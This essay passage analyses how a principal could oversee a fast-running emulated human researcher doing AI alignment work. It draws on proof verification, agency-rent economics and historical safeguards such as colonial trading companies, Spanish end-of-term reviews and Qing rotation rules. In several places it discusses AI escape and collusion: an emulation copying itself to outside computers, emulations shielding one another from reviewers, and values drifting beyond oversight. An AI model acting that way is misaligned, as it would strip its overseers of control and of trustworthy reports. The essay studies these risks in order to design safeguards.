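The written explanation that accompanies a formal proof must be checked separately. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT was given a true statement about a cubic polynomial and a faulty proof that confused a single root with a double one. When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a correct proof with the roots corrected. Lean therefore certified the theorem even though the original argument was wrong.

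Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. One estimate in the written paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version uses five. They do not claim the paper is wrong. Such differences matter to engineers who want to build on a step in the written argument, but not to a principal who needs only the theorem.

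### An experimental claim

Suppose the emulation reports a training method that cuts how often an AI system lies in tests from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. The principal's staff can repeat the training and count the lies. They need to know how to run the experiment, but not how the emulation thought of the method.

Working out what the result means is harder. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on the right answer, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. They argue that human judgement on many fuzzy tasks is systematically flawed. Counting lies is a fairly crisp task, but deciding whether a system that rarely lies in tests will stay honest once people depend on it is a fuzzy one.

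They also warn about adding results together. Ten papers that each indicate a new AI system is safe may all rely on the same assumption. If it is wrong, all ten fail, as copies with a common fault would. An emulation that had worked alone for twenty years might rely on many such assumptions, including some so familiar that it no longer mentioned them.

Scientists have shared mistaken assumptions before. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues credit repeated testing with correcting errors of this kind.

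A reader commenting on an essay about automating alignment research argued that people usually notice bad work eventually. A firm with a poor head of marketing, for example, sees that it has no new customers. The Company's directors could also judge by results, since bad cotton sold badly in London whatever the servant had written about it. But the reader made an exception for alignment and bridges, where failure may come late and be catastrophic. If a safety method failed only once an AI system was powerful enough to escape control, the principal would learn of the fault too late.

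### A judgement about values

Suppose the emulation has thought for thirty subjective years about what AI systems should pursue, and concludes that they should give far more weight to future generations than most people do. No computer or experiment could verify this conclusion. LaCroix (2026) observes in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that normative questions have no single, unambiguous answer to verify against.

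In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) uses "conceptual research" to mean work that people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. He thinks humans have a fairly weak record of judging such work, and cites lasting disagreements in philosophy and politics. A supervisor would therefore have difficulty judging the emulation's conceptual work even before the emulation began studying. Thirty years of study would add to the difficulty, because the emulation would know objections and replies that its supervisor had never encountered.

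The supervisor could instead examine how the researcher reached the conclusion, which Carlsmith calls process-focused evaluation. People do this when they trust a textbook because its writers have a good reputation. The supervisor would ask who the researcher was and whether its values had changed along the way. The plan to upload a trusted person relies on this kind of evidence. But a change in values weakens the evidence most on the questions where the principal especially needs it. A researcher whose values had changed completely could still deliver a sound proof, but its advice about values would no longer be the advice the principal had wanted.

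Carlsmith describes a detective who believes an alibi partly because it is so detailed that the suspect seems unlikely to have invented it. He notes that a superintelligent suspect could have done so. A person of ordinary ability might also manage it, given enough time. At *s* = 1,000, a single night would give an emulation almost two years to prepare its answer.

### Agency rents

Economists have studied agency rents, the gains a delegate keeps because the principal cannot see everything the delegate knows and does.

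Suppose the directors send a servant to buy cotton. A good cargo is worth £2,000 and a poor one £500. He has a two-in-three chance of finding a good cargo if he searches hard, and a one-in-three chance if he buys the first cotton he sees. He would need at least £100 to make up for the effort of searching. If the directors could watch him, they could pay him £100 to search.

The directors see only the cargo, so they have to offer a bonus for a good one. Searching takes £100 worth of effort and raises the servant's chance of earning the bonus by a third, so the bonus must be at least £300. At £300, he earns £200 on average, and the £100 beyond the value of his effort is his agency rent. The directors still expect £1,300 after paying him, compared with £1,000 from a servant who does not search.

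Competition can reduce the rent. If many men wanted the post, the directors could charge £100 for it. An operator who could start a rival emulation at any time would have similar bargaining power, as long as the rivals did not cooperate.

### Are abler delegates more dangerous?

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which AI systems become very good at pursuing whatever people can easily measure, while people gradually lose influence over society. Hanson replied in a blog post, *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, reading Christiano as predicting that agency losses would grow until principals were far worse off than before.

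Hanson said economists had found many things that make delegation harder, including hidden actions, noisy results and delegates who can easily coordinate, but had not found that smarter delegates cause more trouble, other things being equal. Their models usually assume a perfectly rational delegate, and the losses are still modest. He imagined a twelve-year-old monarch choosing people to manage a kingdom, and doubted that more capable managers would leave the child worse off. He put the burden of proof on anyone who expected AI to be radically different.

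In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Stuart Armstrong answered with examples of child monarchs whose ministers overthrew them. Richard III, who was supposed to protect Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. The main administrator of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, deposed the ten-year-old king Athitayawong after 36 days. Armstrong argued that losses in economic models stay limited only because institutions punish serious betrayal. The servant in the cotton example can be lazy, but he has no way to sell the cargo and disappear.

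A commenter objected that Armstrong had selected his cases. If advisers deposed adult rulers as often as children, the examples would not show that a gap in wisdom made betrayal more likely, and nobody in the exchange counted the cases.

Two researchers reviewed the economic models in 2020 and consulted several economists. They searched extensively but found only two papers in which the principal reasoned less well than the delegate. The vast majority of models also assumed that the principal knew every action the delegate could take. The researchers contrasted this assumption with an imaginary machine that reverses ocean acidification by using up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Because the models exclude such surprises, the modest losses they predict are not evidence that surprises won't happen.

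The reviewers also cautioned that small changes in a model's assumptions can change its conclusions, and that rents measure only part of the harm. For example, if a delegate buys a gun with his earnings and later shoots the principal, his rent does not include the harm from the murder. Christiano told them that his own scenario required only ordinary rents, which AI systems could gradually turn into influence.

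Hanson replied that he had only assigned the burden of proof. He said that real delegation is full of surprises, so economists would have had good reason to add surprises to their models if models without them had failed to explain much of it.

The reviewers thought enforceable contracts were plausible while AI systems were about as smart as people, which would include an emulation of an ordinary researcher. A principal who controlled all the hardware could also stop an emulation from seizing anything, whereas a child king's regent might command soldiers. But neither contracts nor control of the hardware protects a principal who follows bad advice, because nobody can punish a fault they have not noticed. Hanson's claim that losses would be modest is therefore believable for work the principal can check. A mistaken safety assessment could lead to the loss of whatever depended on it, even if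 the emulation gained nothing.

### Newer models of delegation

Later work has filled part of the gap that the reviewers found. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) models a principal who hires a more experienced delegate without knowing that some types of delegate exist. The delegate can tell her about them before she offers terms. He may gain by doing so, because otherwise she might offer no contract that suits him, but with more than three types disclosure can become unprofitable. The principal therefore cannot count on an expert to educate her. The model covers types of delegate she was unaware of, but not catastrophic actions she failed to foresee.

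*Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) studies the reverse situation, in which the principal knows how the world works and the delegate is mistaken. The principal learns what the delegate believes by offering a series of contracts. This method would be little help to a supervisor who knew less than the emulation.

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, apply principal-agent theory to language models that take tasks from a supervising program. They add that information can be hidden even without distance, since an operator may be able to read every number inside a model and still not know what the model is computing. A saved emulation would present the same problem, because the principal would have a complete record of the mind but be unable to read the mind's theories from it. Rauba and colleagues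 recommend mechanism design, which means choosing rules and rewards that give agents a reason to be honest. But a principal who rewards honest reports must at least occasionally be able to find out which reports were honest.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that incentive pay does not influence an artificial agent. It describes a trade-off in which giving the agent more freedom to act saves the principal reviewing time but allows more actions to go wrong. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) likewise treats an AI system as carrying out instructions without interests of its own. The older economics fits an emulation better, because an emulation would have such interests.

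However, economists usually take the delegate's wants as given. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out that an AI agent can change after delegation, and the same would be true of an emulation that learned for decades. LaCroix adds that delegation can fail even when both sides want the same thing, if the principal lacks the information to judge the result. Even a loyal emulation could make an honest mistake that nobody else could find.

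Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the problem to a whole economy. Cheaper computing keeps lowering the cost of doing work, but the cost of verifying it depends on human time. They expect competition to push firms into using cheap work that they can't afford to check. According to *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026), AI output can also look competent without being accurate, which leaves more of the checking to the user. An emulation's supervisors, already short of reading time, would also be tempted to accept work unread.

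### More years without more intelligence

Many of these worries concern machines that are cleverer than people or think differently from them. A fast emulation of an ordinary researcher would still be that person, with more years of study. Someone of similar ability could in principle learn what another person had worked out.

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why people may find it hard to spot errors in AI research, and some apply less to an emulation. An AI agent may make mistakes that no person would, such as naming a test file in a way that warns the model being tested, whereas an emulation should make familiar human ones. Training an AI on human approval also tends to leave in the errors that reviewers miss. An emulation wouldn't need that training, though an operator would produce much the same effect by keeping only the copies whose work pleased reviewers.

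They also fear that AI systems will rely on concepts that humans cannot follow. An emulation would begin with human concepts but could develop them for a very long time. Learning is usually faster than discovery, so suppose that one year of study is enough to learn what took a researcher *c* years to work out. After *t* subjective years of work, an outsider would need

catch-up time = *t* / *c*

Nobody knows what *c* would be, and it would depend on how well the emulation explained itself. The table uses two guesses.

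| Subjective years of work | Calendar time at *s* = 1,000 | Study needed if *c* = 20 | Study needed if *c* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 hours | 18 days | 10 weeks |
| 30 | 11 days | 1.5 years | 6 years |
| 100 | 5 weeks | 5 years | 20 years |
| 1,000 | 1 year | 50 years | 200 years |

If *c* = 20, an outsider could learn the work of a subjective century, the length of career Hanson expects, in five years, about the time it takes to earn a doctorate. As successors built on that work, it would become too much for one person to learn. After 800 subjective years, which take less than ten months at *s* = 1,000, an outsider would need forty years of study, about a full working life. Several specialists could divide the subject, but only if its parts could be understood separately.

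The formula does not contain *s*, because thirty years of thought are equally hard to learn however fast they happened. Speed does determine whether outsiders can keep up while the emulation is working. A full-time student can do so only if *c* is at least *s*. At the sceptics' limit of *s* = 5, a student with *c* = 20 could follow the emulation indefinitely. At *s* = 1,000, the same student would need 50 days to learn what the emulation worked out on the first day.

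As an emulation's years of research add up, some kinds of work become uncheckable much sooner than others. A Lean proof of a theorem about whole numbers would remain checkable after a thousand years of research, because outsiders would still understand the statement. A safety claim in the emulation's own terms would become uncheckable once outsiders no longer had time to learn those terms. A judgement about values could be uncheckable from the start, although outsiders could argue with it as long as they understood the reasons for it.

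A principal could postpone that point by asking for better explanations. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that AI agents could periodically condense a large body of research into a few new results that people can check. A separate agent would then test how much the condensed version preserved by trying to predict the original conclusions from it alone. A good condensation would raise *c*.

With an emulation, the operator could also estimate the catch-up time directly by timing how long a fresh copy of the original researcher took to understand the work. If the fresh copy needed ten subjective years at *s* = 1,000, the principal would know within four days that a human of similar ability would need about ten calendar years to check the work.

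## Which historical safeguards other than pay and dismissal would still work?

A principal who cannot judge a result can still check how the delegate behaved while producing it. Governments and trading companies worked hard at this, giving delegates written rules, setting them to watch one another, moving them before they could settle, and reviewing their conduct when they left office. Each method countered a particular cause of drift, so it would help with a fast emulation only if that cause were still present.

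### Instructions written in advance

The Royal African Company gave its captains written instructions before they left England to buy enslaved people in West Africa and carry them to the West Indies. Detailed orders leave a delegate fewer decisions to make, and where they cover a decision, he cannot claim it was his to make.

Ruderman and van Waijenburg (2023) studied 292 of these letters, written between 1685 and 1706. The letters followed a formula, so the historians could trace policy changes by noting when each of 178 commands appeared or disappeared. The early letters contained four kinds of instruction about managing captives, but those of the early 1700s contained fifteen, many of them meant to keep people healthy enough to sell. After a gunpowder explosion destroyed the *Warrington* in 1699, the directors regularly told captains to take special care with their powder.

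Even a growing list of instructions could not cover everything. In 1698 Parliament opened the African trade to any English merchant who paid a 10 per cent duty, and the number of English slave ships more than tripled. Within months the company's directors were telling captains that "where any thing is omitted in your instructions" they should do whatever most benefited the company. This clause restored some of the discretion that the rest of the letter denied them.

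Ruderman and van Waijenburg could not measure how well the instructions worked. The company had almost left the slave trade by the early 1730s, but its new competitors might have ruined it even if every captain had obeyed.

Clear orders would still be useful, because an emulated researcher could exploit vague ones as easily as a captain could. Rules about conduct are the easiest to write in advance because they don't depend on what the research finds. A principal could forbid an emulation from contacting outsiders or starting copies of itself, and require it to record every experiment. The operator's software could also enforce some of these rules directly, whereas the directors had no way to stop a captain at sea.

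Rules about results are much harder to write, because their author can use only the concepts available at the time. Suppose the principal orders the researcher in the earlier example to report any threat to human freedom. If her theory of freedom came to permit manipulation, she could sincerely obey the order and never report a system that manipulates people. A general instruction to do whatever benefits the principal would not help, because she would decide what counts as a benefit.

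The principal would also have to keep the rules up to date. The surviving letters average one every 26 days, during which an emulation at *s* = 1,000 would live through 72 years. Pausing the emulation during each revision would solve this problem, but the principal would still have to think of the right rule before it was needed, whereas the Royal African Company could learn about gunpowder by losing a ship and survive the loss.

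### Monitoring and friendship among sailors

The Dutch East India Company had to control far more people than just its merchants and governors. According to the Huygens Institute's *Data* (2018), just under 5,000 of its ships sailed to Asia between 1602 and 1795. Each ship had a pay ledger listing the personal details and wages of its paid crew, and the surviving ledgers provide 774,200 records.

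*Agents with Principles* (Wezel and Ruef, 2017) used such records to study desertion among more than half a million seafarers between 1700 and 1796. It compared monitoring, which makes a deserter more likely to be caught, with social bonds between shipmates, which give him something to lose by leaving.

Monitoring reduced desertion when the company kept private trade subordinate to its chain of command, but social bonds were more effective when it placed private trade above the chain of command. This may be because officers occupied with their own trade supervised poorly, while a sailor's friends mattered to him whatever the officers were doing.

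Sailors had reasons to desert besides gain. *Cape of storms* (Ulrich, 2015) treats desertion as one way that soldiers, sailors, enslaved people and Khoesan labourers protested against Dutch rule at the Cape. Monitoring might keep a discontented sailor at his post without removing his grievance. An emulation that tried to escape might likewise be protesting about its treatment, and a principal who responded only by tightening security would not find that out.

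An emulation would desert by getting a copy of itself onto somebody else's computers. Monitoring could work well against this, because a large file leaving a data centre is easier to recognise than a bad argument in a research paper. But if a project rewarded its researchers by letting them pursue their own topics, the Dutch findings would be a reason not to rely on monitoring alone.

The value of social bonds would depend on whom they were with. The Hudson's Bay Company benefited from long careers and a culture of loyalty among its recruits. Friendships among emulations might similarly keep one from leaving for a rival. But they would not stop the whole group from leaving together, and they would make each member reluctant to report the others.

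Friendship with people outside would be more useful to the principal, but it is difficult to maintain at *s* = 1,000. After thirty subjective years, a copy might barely remember why it had liked its human colleagues. Short runs would help, because a copy one subjective week past its scan would remember them as clearly as someone returning from a week's holiday.

### Councils and mutual watch

The Royal African Company's factors, who ran its forts on the African coast, inspected the captains' goods. Ships' surgeons certified deaths among the captives, so that a captain could not report living people as dead and sell them for himself. Private traders gave the factors many new chances to cheat. Ruderman and van Waijenburg found that from June 1700 the directors ordered captains to watch the factors as well. A captain had to write down any dealings with private traders and be ready to swear to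 his account.

This took little extra effort, because the captains were going to the forts anyway and would return to report. Chinese emperors of the Qing dynasty (1644–1912) also wanted reports that local superiors could not filter, so they let selected officials write to them in secret palace memorials. Columbia University counts these memorials among the dynasty's innovations in government.

The Spanish Empire provides better evidence about the effect of oversight. Eleven councils of judges, called *audiencias*, supervised the governors of about 330 provinces in the Americas and the Philippines. They could order an inquiry during a governor's term, confirm or overturn the review held when the term ended, and hear appeals from people who had brought cases against him.

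The Crown needed money, so it began selling governorships in 1674 and council seats in 1687. In *Corruption and the Value of Public Office*, Guardado (2018) collected the prices of governorships up to 1751. A governor could enrich himself by overtaxing people or forcing them to work for him, so she reasoned that buyers would pay more where they expected weaker oversight.

Councils in rich provinces might have differed from others in many ways, so Guardado used changes in membership caused by deaths, whose timing had little to do with the value of a governorship. She found that when the share of Spanish-born career officials on a council rose by 10 per cent, the price of the posts it supervised fell by an average of 18 per cent.

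Prices show what buyers expected to gain, which may differ from what they stole, but the buyers were risking their own money on the estimate. The career officials were likely to have better legal training than other members, and less likely to own property or have relatives in office nearby. Having a council was not enough to prevent abuse, because members of some councils joined governors in forcing Indigenous people to buy goods at inflated prices.

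Having emulations watch one another could deter an opportunistic one in the same way, provided the watchers had nothing to gain from its misconduct. For example, a reviewer's retirement should not depend on the success of the project under review. Reviewers should not be copies of the researchers, and a principal could start each reviewer from a state saved before it met the researchers.

These precautions are less effective when a whole group's values change in the same way. The members would consider one another's secrecy proper and report nothing, and they might also win over the outside reviewers.

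### Rotation and the rule of avoidance

Qing emperors tried to prevent local capture by controlling where officials served. Under the rule of avoidance, a centrally appointed official could not serve in his native province, so he would arrive without relatives to favour or old friends to protect. The Spanish Crown had similar rules for its council members. According to Guardado, they moved to another council after five years and could not marry local women or acquire property in the territory they governed.

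The Chinese rule had a large gap. *Bureaucracy from the Bottom Up* (2025) describes lower-ranking officials who could serve in their home areas. They outnumbered the county magistrates, often stayed in office longer, and knew the local dialects and customs. Below them were the county office's clerks and messengers, whom Reed's *Talons and Teeth* (2000) treats as more important representatives of the state, in the eyes of commoners, than the appointed officials. A magistrate from another province had few local ties, but he had to govern through people who were well connected locally.

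Emperors used avoidance for a long time, which suggests that they valued it, but we can't tell from this how much capture it prevented. It also had a drawback, because someone who knows the area may govern it better than an outsider, even though the centre can trust the outsider more easily.

An isolated group of emulations would have no native province to avoid. Its members could still capture one another, and a principal might try to prevent this by moving them among teams. Suppose a hundred emulations work in ten teams, and each moves to a new team every subjective year. This would make it hard for small factions to form. But every emulation could have served in every team after nine moves, or a little over three days at *s* = 1,000, so an idea that began in one team would have had many chances to reach the rest.

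Rotation worked on magistrates because they came from outside the places they governed, but a sealed group has no outside source of replacements. The nearest equivalent is a fresh copy made from the original saved state, so a reset would serve the same purpose as rotation, with the loss of learning already described.

Even then, the principal would face the problem of the clerks, because a new copy would depend on its predecessors' notes, the AI tools they had adjusted and the technicians who ran the machines. Influence would tend to pass to whatever stayed in place while the researchers changed. The principal would therefore need to inspect the notes and tools, and perhaps rotate the technicians too.

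Rules against conflicts of interest would transfer more easily. A principal could forbid an emulation from reviewing a theory it had helped build, or the work of a team it had recently left. Such a rule would not require reviewers from outside the whole group, and the emulations' speed would not make it harder to enforce.

However, the principal might break its own rules. During financial crises, the Spanish Crown sold council members permission to avoid a transfer, marry locally or buy property. A project racing a rival would be under similar pressure to keep its most productive researcher beyond the agreed term. Each exception could look reasonable because the researcher's value would come from its long service.

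### Review at the end of a term

The Spanish Crown also reviewed officials when they left their posts, using a procedure called the *residencia* in Castile and, from 1501, in the Americas. The official had to stay where he had governed while a judge questioned witnesses in secret and examined his records. Then anyone he had wronged could bring a public complaint. He had to show that he had been reviewed before he could take another post.

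Judges often found faults but seldom punished them severely. *Funcionarios ante la justicia* (Jiménez Pelayo, 2009) examines the reviews of 22 district officials under the court at Guadalajara, mostly in the eighteenth century. Eighteen of them faced charges. The sentences of five are missing, and only two of the other seventeen were found guilty. One was Miguel de Saldaña, who had not handed over the tribute he owed. He ignored an order to stay in his district, left for Guadalajara with his family and belongings, and was detained there.

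Matías de Villalvazo faced more serious accusations. Indigenous villagers from Copala said he had taken their land and water, kept stocks and shackles on his estate, and had his servants tie people up for flogging. The villagers did not prove their case in the time allowed, so the judgement called him a good minister who deserved other posts. Villagers were still fighting his heirs over the land in the early nineteenth century.

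Results varied by region and rank. Jiménez Pelayo cites an earlier study of 26 final verdicts on governors and their deputies in Nueva Vizcaya, in northern Mexico. Fifteen officials were cleared, two were barred from judicial office for two years, and the rest were fined. *El juicio de residencia en Castilla e Indias en el Antiguo Régimen* (Heredia López, 2022) reports that in a sample of 1,394 reviews in Castile between 1558 and 1658, the great majority of district governors passed.

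The reviews were lenient partly because the judge was often the official's successor, who would later be reviewed by his own successor and had good reason to hope for gentle treatment. Witnesses might also fear reprisals, and some officials made private settlements. The review of the Marquis of Castelfuerte, a viceroy of Peru, praised his honesty, although he had secretly taken payments for appointments. The encyclopedia entry *Residencia* describes the reviews as often completely ineffective.

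That may be too harsh. A low conviction rate could mean that judges were lenient, or that the prospect of a review had kept officials honest. Heredia López argues that sentences alone cannot settle the matter. Some officials lost their posts or paid heavy fines, and a few were executed. One viceroy of New Spain complained that fear of accusations hampered good government. He had an interest in weaker scrutiny, but his complaint suggests that at least some officials took the threat seriously. Guardado's prices also suggest this, since the councils' powers included confirming these reviews. However, her results do not separate the effect of the reviews from that of the councils' other powers.

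A principal could correct several of the procedure's faults. A paused emulation could not flee as Saldaña did, and records of its work would be harder to hide than Castelfuerte's payments. Someone other than the successor could do the review, which would remove the old incentive for leniency.

The public complaints would be harder to replace. The people of Copala knew who had taken their water, but people endangered by a flawed safety method might not know it existed, and the harm might appear years after the review had cleared the researcher. Other emulations and the technicians could complain about what they had seen, but they could not speak for victims nobody had yet identified.

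Reviews would also need to be frequent in calendar time. At *s* = 1,000, a governor's five-year term would last about 44 hours. Castilian law set thirty days for a *residencia*, although many took longer. If an emulation were paused for a thirty-day review after every five subjective years, its average speed-up would fall to 57. That is still fast, but five subjective years is a long time to leave a mind unexamined if its values may change.

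### Guarding against a change of mind

Most of these safeguards countered opportunism, and they relied on the delegate still wanting familiar things such as money, office and freedom from prison. A principal can use them on an emulation once it knows what the emulation wants. If the emulation's values change, it may no longer care about the same penalties, and it may not think it has done anything it should confess.

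A safeguard can address changes in a delegate's values only by shaping what the delegate experiences or by revealing what it has come to want. Avoidance and rotation shaped officials' experiences by limiting the ties that might change their loyalties. The East India Company also tried to shape experience, through its household at Surat and the daily prayers held there. Social bonds could do so too if they kept a delegate attached to people who shared the principal's aims.

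The historical evidence for these methods is much weaker. Historians can count desertions, convictions and the prices of offices, but nobody questioned Qing magistrates about their values before and after each posting. Investigators who knew whom James Kirkpatrick had married at Hyderabad still could not easily tell whether the marriage had changed what he wanted.

Principals may also have had less reason to develop such methods. Few delegates spent more than thirty or forty years abroad, and illness or retirement ended the careers of those whose loyalties had slowly shifted. Illness and old age would not force an emulation to stop working.
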